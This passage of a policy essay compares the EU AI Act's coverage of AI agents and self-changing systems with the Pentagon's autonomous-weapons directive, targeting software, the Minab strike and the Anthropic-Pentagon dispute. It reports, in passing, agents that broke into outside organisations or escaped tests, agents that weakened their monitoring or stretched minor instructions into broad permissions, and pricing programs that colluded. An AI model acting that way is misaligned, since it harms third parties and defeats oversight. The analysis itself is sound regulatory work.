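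One defence of this result is that a company chooses its payment agent and loses its own money if the agent makes a mistake, so it already has good reasons to be careful, whereas job applicants don't choose the software that ranks them. This is a strong argument for having the list, but it doesn't cover agents that harm outsiders. The organisations whose systems agents broke into in 2026 had no more choice than job applicants do, and the best-documented cases involved no listed use.

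### When a high-risk system learns

Many high-risk systems change after their first assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The FDA similarly authorises plans for future changes to medical devices.

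For example, the provider of a hiring system might plan to retrain it every three months and promise that women's chance of selection will stay at least 90 per cent of men's. If the figure for the next version is 93 per cent, the provider can release it without a new assessment. If it is 84 per cent, the change is outside the plan and probably counts as a substantial modification.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns later. Suppose the hiring system picks 20 of 200 applicants for interview and then learns from how the interviews went. It gets no interview data on the other 180, so retraining can't show which of them it was wrong to reject. If the system started with a slight bias against people over 50, retraining might never correct it. Providers have to eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible.

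Like the FDA's plans, these rules suit periodic retraining much better than agents that write notes for themselves. Nannini and colleagues call the gradual change in such agents runtime behavioural drift. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. This strict reading would keep many agents with memory out of hiring and lending, but it seems justified because the agents that Liang and colleagues tested readily turned a minor instruction into a general permission.

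A bigger weakness is that the rules on learning apply only to high-risk systems. Setting petrol prices is not listed as a high-risk use, so a pricing program could learn to collude without its owner needing a new assessment under the Act.

The Act also exempts any type of high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect, until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether learning counts as a change in design. If it doesn't, a hiring system launched in November 2027 could behave very differently by 2030 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

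### Goals, autonomy and loss of control

The rules for high-risk systems don't depend on how open-ended a system's goal is. The rules for models come closer. The Commission can decide that a model below the computing threshold poses systemic risk, and Annex XIII lists the criteria. They include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, which can be decisive according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

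The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to assess the risk of loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists power-seeking and self-improvement among the possible causes. Signatories also have to consider whether a model can make long-term plans, evade oversight or automate AI research.

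The Code covers both open-ended goals and self-modification, but Nannini and colleagues, in a footnote, assign systems that change their own goals or field of use without outside control to "the domain of science fiction". That may be fair for goals, but OpenAI's agents have already weakened the monitoring meant to control them.

Enforcement may be the Code's main problem. In an open letter in November 2026, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these, for example by checking how much computing power a company used (letter summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to *EU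 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The rules for models also barely cover the scaffold. A company that ran something like the Darwin Gödel Machine on someone else's model would not become a provider of that model under the one-third rule, because rewriting a scaffold involves no training. If the system had no listed use either, the company would have few duties under the Act. The model's developer is supposed to consider how others might use its model, but can't test a scaffold that doesn't exist yet.

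### Models that have not been released

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that does AI research inside a laboratory might be exempt from these duties.

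These exemptions let developers experiment without completing full legal documentation for every prototype. They make much less sense if an unreleased model can escape the laboratory and get into other people's computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

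The exemption for prototypes, read literally, seems to cover the unreleased models. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count the period from the start of the main training run as part of a model's life cycle, which suggests that a provider's duties can begin well before release. Whether the exemption applies may also differ between incidents, since some involved internal research models and others involved models the company sells.

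The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and how they have changed their safety practices. Uuk says the Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can learn a lot by asking, but that doesn't mean it can fine a company for what an unreleased model did.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

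In September 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it would regulate agents (Bertuzzi 2025, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*). The Commission's published position is that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. It calls its views "only preliminary". In November 2026, the Act's advisory forum was still discussing whether to make agents one of its topics.

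Nannini and colleagues defend the lack of a separate category for agents, for much the same reason that others defend the Act's broad definition of AI. They think a provider should start by listing every external action its agent can take, the systems it connects to and the people it could affect. They also want limits on an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the language model. For example, an agent that only needs to read email should be technically unable to send or delete it. This advice is close to regulating authority to act, though companies would follow it to meet the Act's other requirements.

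They are less satisfied with the help companies get. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also cite a report by the Future Society, a policy organisation, which expects the technical standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

Reed and colleagues are more critical of the Act itself. They argue that its detailed procedures impose steps that may not suit a particular use, while missing risks that nobody expected in 2024. They also point out that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. In the office example, the model's developer knows where the model tends to fail, but the warehouse company using it for hiring does not. The developer doesn't know about that use, and commercial secrecy may stop anyone from putting the two facts together.

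Even so, they conclude that the basic tools of regulation are still appropriate for agents. They want suppliers to share more information and regulators to monitor systems in use, probably with the help of other AI systems. Microsoft funded the work, but the proposals would put more duties on AI suppliers, so it does not look like a defence of Microsoft's interests.

Supporters of the Act can also point out that the Commission can update parts of it without a new law. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and it can change both the list and the computing threshold (European Commission, 2025). But under Article 7, it can add a use only in an area that is already on the list. It could add another hiring task, for example, but a general category for agents that can spend money without approval would need new legislation.

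### The computing threshold and biological tools

The 10^25 threshold is a rough measure of how capable a general-purpose model is, and a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it. It is a much worse measure for narrow tools that design proteins or viruses. The largest version of the genome model Evo 2 has about 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold.

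Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would not solve this problem. The threshold matters only for general-purpose models, those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies mainly by being able to generate language, or turn text into images or video, but Evo 2 generates DNA. As Nannini and colleagues note, even a model at the frontier of capability could in principle be too narrow to count as general-purpose. A lower threshold would therefore bring in more language models and probably still leave out Evo 2. The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, an exemption that might cover many biological tools whatever their size.

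The threshold helps indirectly, because a language model that can guide an amateur through laboratory work or operate a design tool is probably above it. To cover the design tools themselves, legislators would need a test based on what a model can produce, such as the risk index from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

In June 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to approve a regulation to simplify the Act (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The regulation, numbered 2026/1744, took effect in late July, three days after publication (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). It mainly delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. The table compares the old and new dates.

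| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of people without consent and for child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
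| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards were originally due in April 2025, but the first appeared only in October 2026 and the rest were still in development.

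In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, not that it neglects agents. Because of the delay, a company that uses the office agent to reject job applicants has no high-risk duties until December 2027, even though the developer of the language model already has to assess the risk of losing control of the model.

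The amendment did little about the gaps in the rules for agents and changing systems. The recitals that explain it don't mention agents, and they propose no change to the computing threshold or the rules on substantial modification. The amendment may help a little with supervision, because the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group and can examine the model and the agent together. National authorities would still supervise the Lyon firm's agent because its model comes from another company.

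The new ban covers systems intended to make the forbidden images, and also any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of an image generator therefore can't avoid the ban just by stating a different intended purpose, such as editing holiday photos.

Legislators could write a similar rule for agents, requiring safeguards wherever an agent could foreseeably cause serious harm by acting without anyone's approval, whatever its provider says it is for. Harmful actions are harder to define than forbidden images, since deleting a file may be what the user wants. The rule would probably have to name specific powers, such as making large payments or changing code on other people's computers.

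## The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by what they can do once activated, whereas the EU AI Act classifies software mostly by how people built it and what they say it is for. The department issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. President Trump has ordered another revision.

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself once someone has activated it. Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. A drone that flies itself across a continent but waits for a pilot to choose its target is therefore not an autonomous weapon. A gun bolted to a ship's deck is one if it can select and engage targets by itself.

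### Who chooses the target

The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, and it treats autonomous weapons that an operator supervises as a special case.

| Class | Who selects the target | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Selects each target, or a specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable |
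| Other autonomous | The weapon | None after activation |

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets by itself, suggest them to an operator, decide when to fire and steer itself on the final approach. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could fly on without a radio signal and use computer vision to prioritise targets. The attack fits the semi-autonomous class because people had chosen the groups.

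Whether a weapon is acting autonomously can therefore depend on what counts as a group. The directive's glossary gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and adds that a type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a "specific target group". Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy 11 tanks that a scout has just seen crossing a bridge. The commander has selected the targets, so the drones are acting semi-autonomously. If the order is to destroy any tank of that model within 10 kilometres of the bridge, the drones select the targets.

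The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) used the same phrase without defining it. Someone reading it broadly could have counted all the enemy's tanks as one group, which would have made hardly any weapon autonomous. The 2023 glossary rules this out, but hard cases remain. Just Security gives the example of a formation that scatters for cover in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether anyone has selected them.

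The definitions also use different criteria. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to attack only targets that an operator has selected, so some weapons fit both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still decided whether it attacked.

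The directive resolves this overlap mostly by intended use. A weapon needs senior approval as an autonomous weapon if people intend to use its autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. If nobody intends to use it autonomously, it doesn't need that approval, whatever its software could do. Commanders need permission to change how they use it, but the change itself might take only a new setting. The EU AI Act also relies on intended purpose and has a similar weakness.

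### The Harpy drone

These definitions don't mention machine learning. Gregory Allen emphasised this in 2022 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, using the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from around the early 1990s. The Harpy carries a library of enemy radar signals. In autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours. If it detects a signal that matches the library, it flies to the source and attacks without needing anyone to approve the target.

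A much simplified library might list a radar that transmits at 3.1 gigahertz and sends 400 pulses a second. If the drone's receiver picks up a signal within 1 per cent of both numbers, the drone attacks. This is fixed-rule automation, like Robodebt's averaging. The rule doesn't cover the radar's surroundings, so the drone would attack even if the radar was beside a school.

Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the glossary supports a firmer answer. A model of radar is a type of target, not a specific target group, so someone who launches a Harpy to hunt for that model leaves the selection of a specific target group to the drone. The manufacturer also calls the Harpy autonomous.

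Ukrainian intelligence says Russia was using the V2U drone by February 2025. The drone reportedly uses AI to recognise, select and attack targets without an operator. Its technology is some 30 years newer than the Harpy's, but both drones are in the same class under the directive.

### Two approvals and four exemptions

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, once before formal development and again before the military uses them operationally. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

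The officials must verify seven points at each stage. Before development, for example, they check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Before operational use, they check that trained operators can readily understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. Both stages include a legal review.

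The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version also allowed waivers, except for the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of their weapons.

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which people intend them to work autonomously;
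- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too large a number;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive weapons are exempt only if they attack "materiel", meaning military equipment, rather than people. The 2023 revision widened the defensive exemptions. The 2012 version covered only places and vehicles with people in them, and did not mention networked defences, in which the weapon is located away from the base it protects.

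Exempt weapons must still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary approval process for buying weapons. Like all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, they must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The exemption for defensive weapons covers systems like the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired at in that phase of the war, nine were ballistic missiles and two were these jets.

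Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has described it as having "automated operations" that a human can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The directive did not exist in 2003, and the Patriot had been in service since the early 1980s. But a new system like it would probably be exempt from senior review. It could qualify as a defensive weapon if it fired by itself under supervision, and it would be semi-autonomous if the crew had to approve each target.

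The restriction to materiel would not have protected the three men. It bars a weapon from selecting people as targets, but a jet counts as materiel even with two people inside it. The exemption therefore covers both a system that shoots at missiles, which carry nobody, and one that may mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

There is a good reason for the exemption, though. Suppose a battery detects six missiles 60 kilometres away, travelling at 1,500 metres a second. They will arrive in 40 seconds. If the crew needs 20 seconds to check each one, it can approve shots at only two, and the other four get through. An automatic defence may therefore be much safer for people on the base than one that waits for the crew to approve each shot.

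Automation's share of the blame is also unclear. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor friendly-aircraft identification systems and the difficulty of combining data from the Patriot's radar with data from other sensors. In a 2017 paper for CNAS, a think tank, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, attributed the deaths to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

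The human failures followed 12 years in which Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing from July 2003. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied", the briefing said (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)). The general in charge of air defence artillery worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. By contrast, Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet false alarm in 1983 partly because he didn't fully trust his computers. Even a crew with the authority to stop every shot gives little protection if it trusts its computer too much.

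A senior review might have caught some of this, since the officials have to consider risks to non-targets and whether operators understand the system's limits. But Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board found the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that a robust fix had never won enough support. So another review would have helped only if the reviewers had refused to approve the system until the problem was fixed.

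Two shoot-downs in one war make a blanket exemption for defensive weapons hard to justify. They can't show that these weapons are more dangerous than offensive ones, particularly as armies have used the defensive ones so much more. A better exemption might depend on whether crewed aircraft are likely to be nearby. A gun that shoots down small drones over a remote base could skip the senior review, while a long-range missile battery in airspace full of friendly jets would still need it.

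### The mistaken belief in a human in the loop

Many people, including senior officers, think the directive requires a person to approve every attack. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop", as opposed to "on the loop", where a person watches and can intervene.

Allen quotes two officers who made this mistake in 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said he thought the policy required a human in the decision-making process for lethal attacks on people. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the 2012 version of the policy, which was then in force, or in the 2023 version.

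One aim of the 2023 revision was to clear up the confusion. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for it, told reporters that the department wanted "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" (Breaking Defense (2023)). He also said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

It doesn't seem to have worked. In 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This may be true of how American forces use their offensive weapons, since Just Security knows of no reports that the US has deployed a fully autonomous one. But it is wrong about the directive, which expressly allows defensive weapons that fire without an operator's approval.

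Two months before that article, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) had explained that the "human judgment" required by the directive means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. On this reading, a commander who studies a map, checks for friendly radars and launches a Harpy on a nine-hour flight may have exercised enough judgment, though nobody looks at the target before the Harpy explodes.

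The Pentagon doesn't define how much judgment is "appropriate." The US told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. That flexibility is reasonable, since a crew facing six missiles can't deliberate as long as a pilot planning tomorrow's raid. But it also makes it easy for readers to misread the phrase as meaning whatever level of control they already have in mind.

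The misunderstanding has harmed the military. Shooting down drones that attack a base is close to the clearest case for the defensive exemption, yet Pelini, whose job was to work out what such defences needed, believed that policy forbade automating the decision to fire. Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that some leaders in the department treated the review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade". Neither Allen nor Kahn names a weapon that this delayed, so it is hard to say how much harm it did.

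By 2022, no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the senior review, so the review had no record of stopping bad weapons or approving good ones. Allen considers the lack of attempts the strongest proof of the review's rigor. Kahn's account suggests instead that people avoided the review because they thought it was a ban.

Critics of autonomous weapons misread the directive as well. Human Rights Watch described the 2012 version as the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and Kahn thinks this helped inspire the campaign for a total ban. Human Rights Watch (2023) later called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons.

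For the public, the opposite effect of this error matters more. Someone who hears from an official that a human is always in the loop has little reason to ask for a rule that would guarantee it.

### Retraining a weapon's software

A weapon that recognises targets with machine learning needs new training data as the enemy repaints its vehicles or covers them with nets. Allen pointed out in 2022 that the directive didn't explain whether each retrained version would need the full senior review. He warned that if each one did, the review, already a formidable barrier, might become insurmountable. Without retraining, though, a model can get worse as conditions change.

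He proposed that the officials approve the process instead. They would judge how the developers collect new data and test each update, and would list in advance the new features that require another review. This closely resembles the FDA's plans for medical software that changes after approval.

The 2023 version adopts part of the idea. A modified weapon needs two new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, putting it outside the scope of their approval. Smaller changes don't need a senior review, but they still need testing to check that critical safety features have not got worse. The directive also requires tests of whether engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon on new data, so it treats fast retraining as a safety measure as well as a risk.

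It is hard to decide which changes are substantial. Suppose a drone's image classifier mistakes 1 in 10,000 civilian lorries for missile launchers. After retraining on pictures from a new front, it finds more of the real launchers but mistakes 1 in 1,000 lorries for them. Its mission and intended targets are the same. Its algorithm is also the same if "algorithm" means only the code, but not if it includes the weights. The directive sets no numerical limit for deciding such cases, whereas an FDA plan normally would.

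Testing might not find the change either. If the new version makes a mistake on one lorry in 1,000, there is about a 37 per cent chance that it makes none in a test of 1,000 lorries, and a 5 per cent chance in a test of 3,000. Testers would therefore need thousands of suitable images after every retraining, and the result would mean little if those images didn't resemble the battlefield.

Some of the rules seem better suited to older software. The directive requires testers to look for new "operating states", which describe the system's status. A simple drone might have three: searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining the classifier could change which lorries the drone attacks without adding a fourth state, so a check for new states would miss the change.

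The arrangement also depends heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which sets the standards for testing changes and decides when some of the tests are needed. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A smaller office could still write good standards, but it would have trouble checking frequent updates to many weapons.

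The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. The requirement to test changes would presumably apply, but such a weapon, like the pricing programs, might have no settled version to test.

### Radar signals and learned images

The best argument for defining autonomous weapons by function is that the definition has lasted. It covers both the Harpy, which was already old when the Pentagon wrote the definition, and drones with computer vision, which hardly existed then. A definition based on machine learning would have left out the Harpy, much as the EU AI Act's definition leaves out a program like Robodebt's.

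It would also have invited arguments about what AI is. Allen notes that people once called IBM's chess computer Deep Blue AI, but call its stronger successors apps. Russian manufacturers describe their robotic weapons as AI whether or not they use machine learning. Allen also wonders whether the whole F-35 fighter programme would count as an AI weapon if one of the aircraft's sensors used AI. Kahn thinks debates about autonomous weapons have suffered from treating AI and autonomy as the same thing, and credits the 2023 version with separating them.

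The objection is that the directive puts a radar seeker and a learned image classifier in one class although they fail differently. If the Harpy's library has 40 entries, testers can play it all 40 signals and then those of the civilian radars most likely to confuse it. A classifier that has to recognise 100 kinds of vehicle from 36 angles, in 10 kinds of weather and under 20 kinds of camouflage, would have to handle 720,000 combinations. It may fail on some of them for reasons nobody can work out from its weights.

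This is a sound argument for testing the two weapons differently, and the directive partly allows for it. It sets extra requirements for systems with AI capabilities, including evidence that the AI is robust and consistent with the department's ethical principles. Allen had asked the department to define "AI-enabled", but the 2023 glossary still doesn't, so people can dispute which weapons need the extra tests. The consequences are limited, because a weapon without the label still has to pass the general tests. By contrast, software outside the EU's definition isn't covered by the AI Act at all.

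The objection is much weaker as an argument against reviewing both weapons. A radar seeker is more predictable, but it will still attack a matching radar beside a school. With either weapon, nobody checks the chosen target before the explosion, and that seems a better reason for a senior review than how the software recognises the target.

The function test doesn't account for how much software can influence a choice that a person formally makes. If a learned classifier proposes 200 targets and an operator approves each one after a few seconds, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though the classifier's mistakes may determine who is killed.

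## Targeting software and the 2026 dispute over US policy

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that aren't weapons. An agent that the military built to hack computers would need no senior review under it, even if the agent could switch off the power to a city. Most targeting software wouldn't need one either, because it finds, ranks or recommends targets but doesn't itself release a weapon.

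In 2026 the gap for targeting software became a practical problem. American forces used such software to help attack more than 1,000 targets on the first day of a war with Iran, and an early strike in the war hit a girls' school. Meanwhile, the US government and the AI company Anthropic were arguing over a different kind of system, weapons that need no human operator.

### From sensor to strike

The best-known American targeting software is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Palantir now supplies a much larger version, the Maven Smart System. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, made it a formal Pentagon programme. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that this decision effectively made Maven the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services.

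Software can help at several stages of a strike. Satellites and drones collect images, and a model picks out possible targets, such as missile launchers. In target development, planners work out what each object is, who uses it and whether they may lawfully attack it. In weaponeering, they choose a weapon and the point it should hit. Someone then recommends the attack, a commander approves it, and a crew carries it out. A system like Maven combines information from different sources so that planners can see it in one place. According to Bondar and Mande, Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and is less suited to managing airspace or directing thousands of drones at once.

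None of this makes Maven an autonomous weapon. Suppose software finds a building, ranks it first on a list, picks the bomb and drafts the order. An officer reads the order for ten seconds and approves it, and the bomb flies to the coordinates it was given. Under the directive, an operator has selected the target, even though the software did nearly all of the selecting.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon had used a lot of this kind of software to plan strikes in Iran. Planners used to ask it how to destroy a particular target, he said, but now they also ask it which targets to attack. Ordinary planning involves many specialists who check each other's work. Clark doubts that anyone can check a model in the same way, because understanding how it reached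 a decision is almost impossible.

### The Minab school strike

The school was in the Iranian town of Minab, and the strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). NOTUS reports that the US had labelled the school a military facility, apparently because its data was out of date. Other press accounts, citing American officials, also blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

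Until it does, nobody outside the investigation can say how much AI contributed. Old data can mislead planners even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

The pace of the attacks doesn't settle the question either, because planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier and could have worked in parallel. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but twenty teams splitting the work would have had nearly half an hour to check each target.

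Still, targeting software can make old data much more dangerous without adding any errors of its own. In an invented example, 2 per cent of the entries in a target database are wrong. A staff that attacks 100 targets and catches nine-tenths of the errors makes 0.2 mistaken strikes on average. With new software, the same staff attacks 1,000 targets but in its hurry catches only half of the errors, so it makes 10 mistaken strikes. That is 50 times as many from the same database, because the volume is ten times higher and the share of errors missed is five times higher. Robodebt's averaging became a disaster for much the same reasons.

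### Anthropic's two refusals

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic has said the military and other security agencies use its Claude models for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that American forces also used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, although Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using its models to incite violence or design weapons.

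Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon how it was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict the military's use of the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy on 9 January that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

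Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies, but it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but argued that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it. He gave the military up to six months to switch to other products.

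Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A federal court in California granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request for a stay. According to the Congressional Research Service, that refusal undid the injunction.

Both cases were still open in June, when Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, even though the government had called the company a security risk.

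### Whether "fully autonomous weapons" was the right line

The Pentagon's known uses of Claude are in analysis and planning. It is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate the 1,000 attacks on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. Anthropic had therefore refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons, which nobody had reported, but allowed its use in analysis and planning, where it may have influenced who was killed.

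The company's choice has a good defence. A contract also covers future uses, so a promise to allow all lawful purposes would have let the Pentagon put Claude in a drone a year later. The word "lawful" would have been little protection, since US policy permits autonomous weapons. The two uses also differ because a planner can reject a bad recommendation, whereas nobody checks the target that an autonomous weapon selects.

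But that difference depends on whether the planner has the time and information to notice a mistake. If the planner sees only the outdated database entry that the model used, the check adds almost nothing.

A ban on planning would have been hard for Anthropic to demand, because planning was one of the main things the military wanted Claude for. Anthropic could have asked for narrower conditions, such as a contract term requiring someone to look at recent images of a building before the military attacked it on Claude's recommendation. Anthropic would have had trouble verifying compliance on a classified network, but the condition would have matched the known use much better than a restriction on full autonomy.

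The government's strongest argument is that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the country fights. Bondar and Mande similarly think the military should own the software that commands drones, so that it doesn't depend on a chief executive's decisions. This is a serious objection to giving any supplier a veto, but it doesn't settle what the government's own rules should be.

If a human is always in the loop, as the Pentagon says, Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons would have had little effect on the military. The dispute was probably more about who gets to set limits than about any weapon the Pentagon was ready to use. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, called it "a contract issue that got out of hand".

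### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, sets a new policy on AI in national security. It requires Hegseth to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum gives general aims, such as adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but doesn't mention the definition of an autonomous weapon or any particular exemption.

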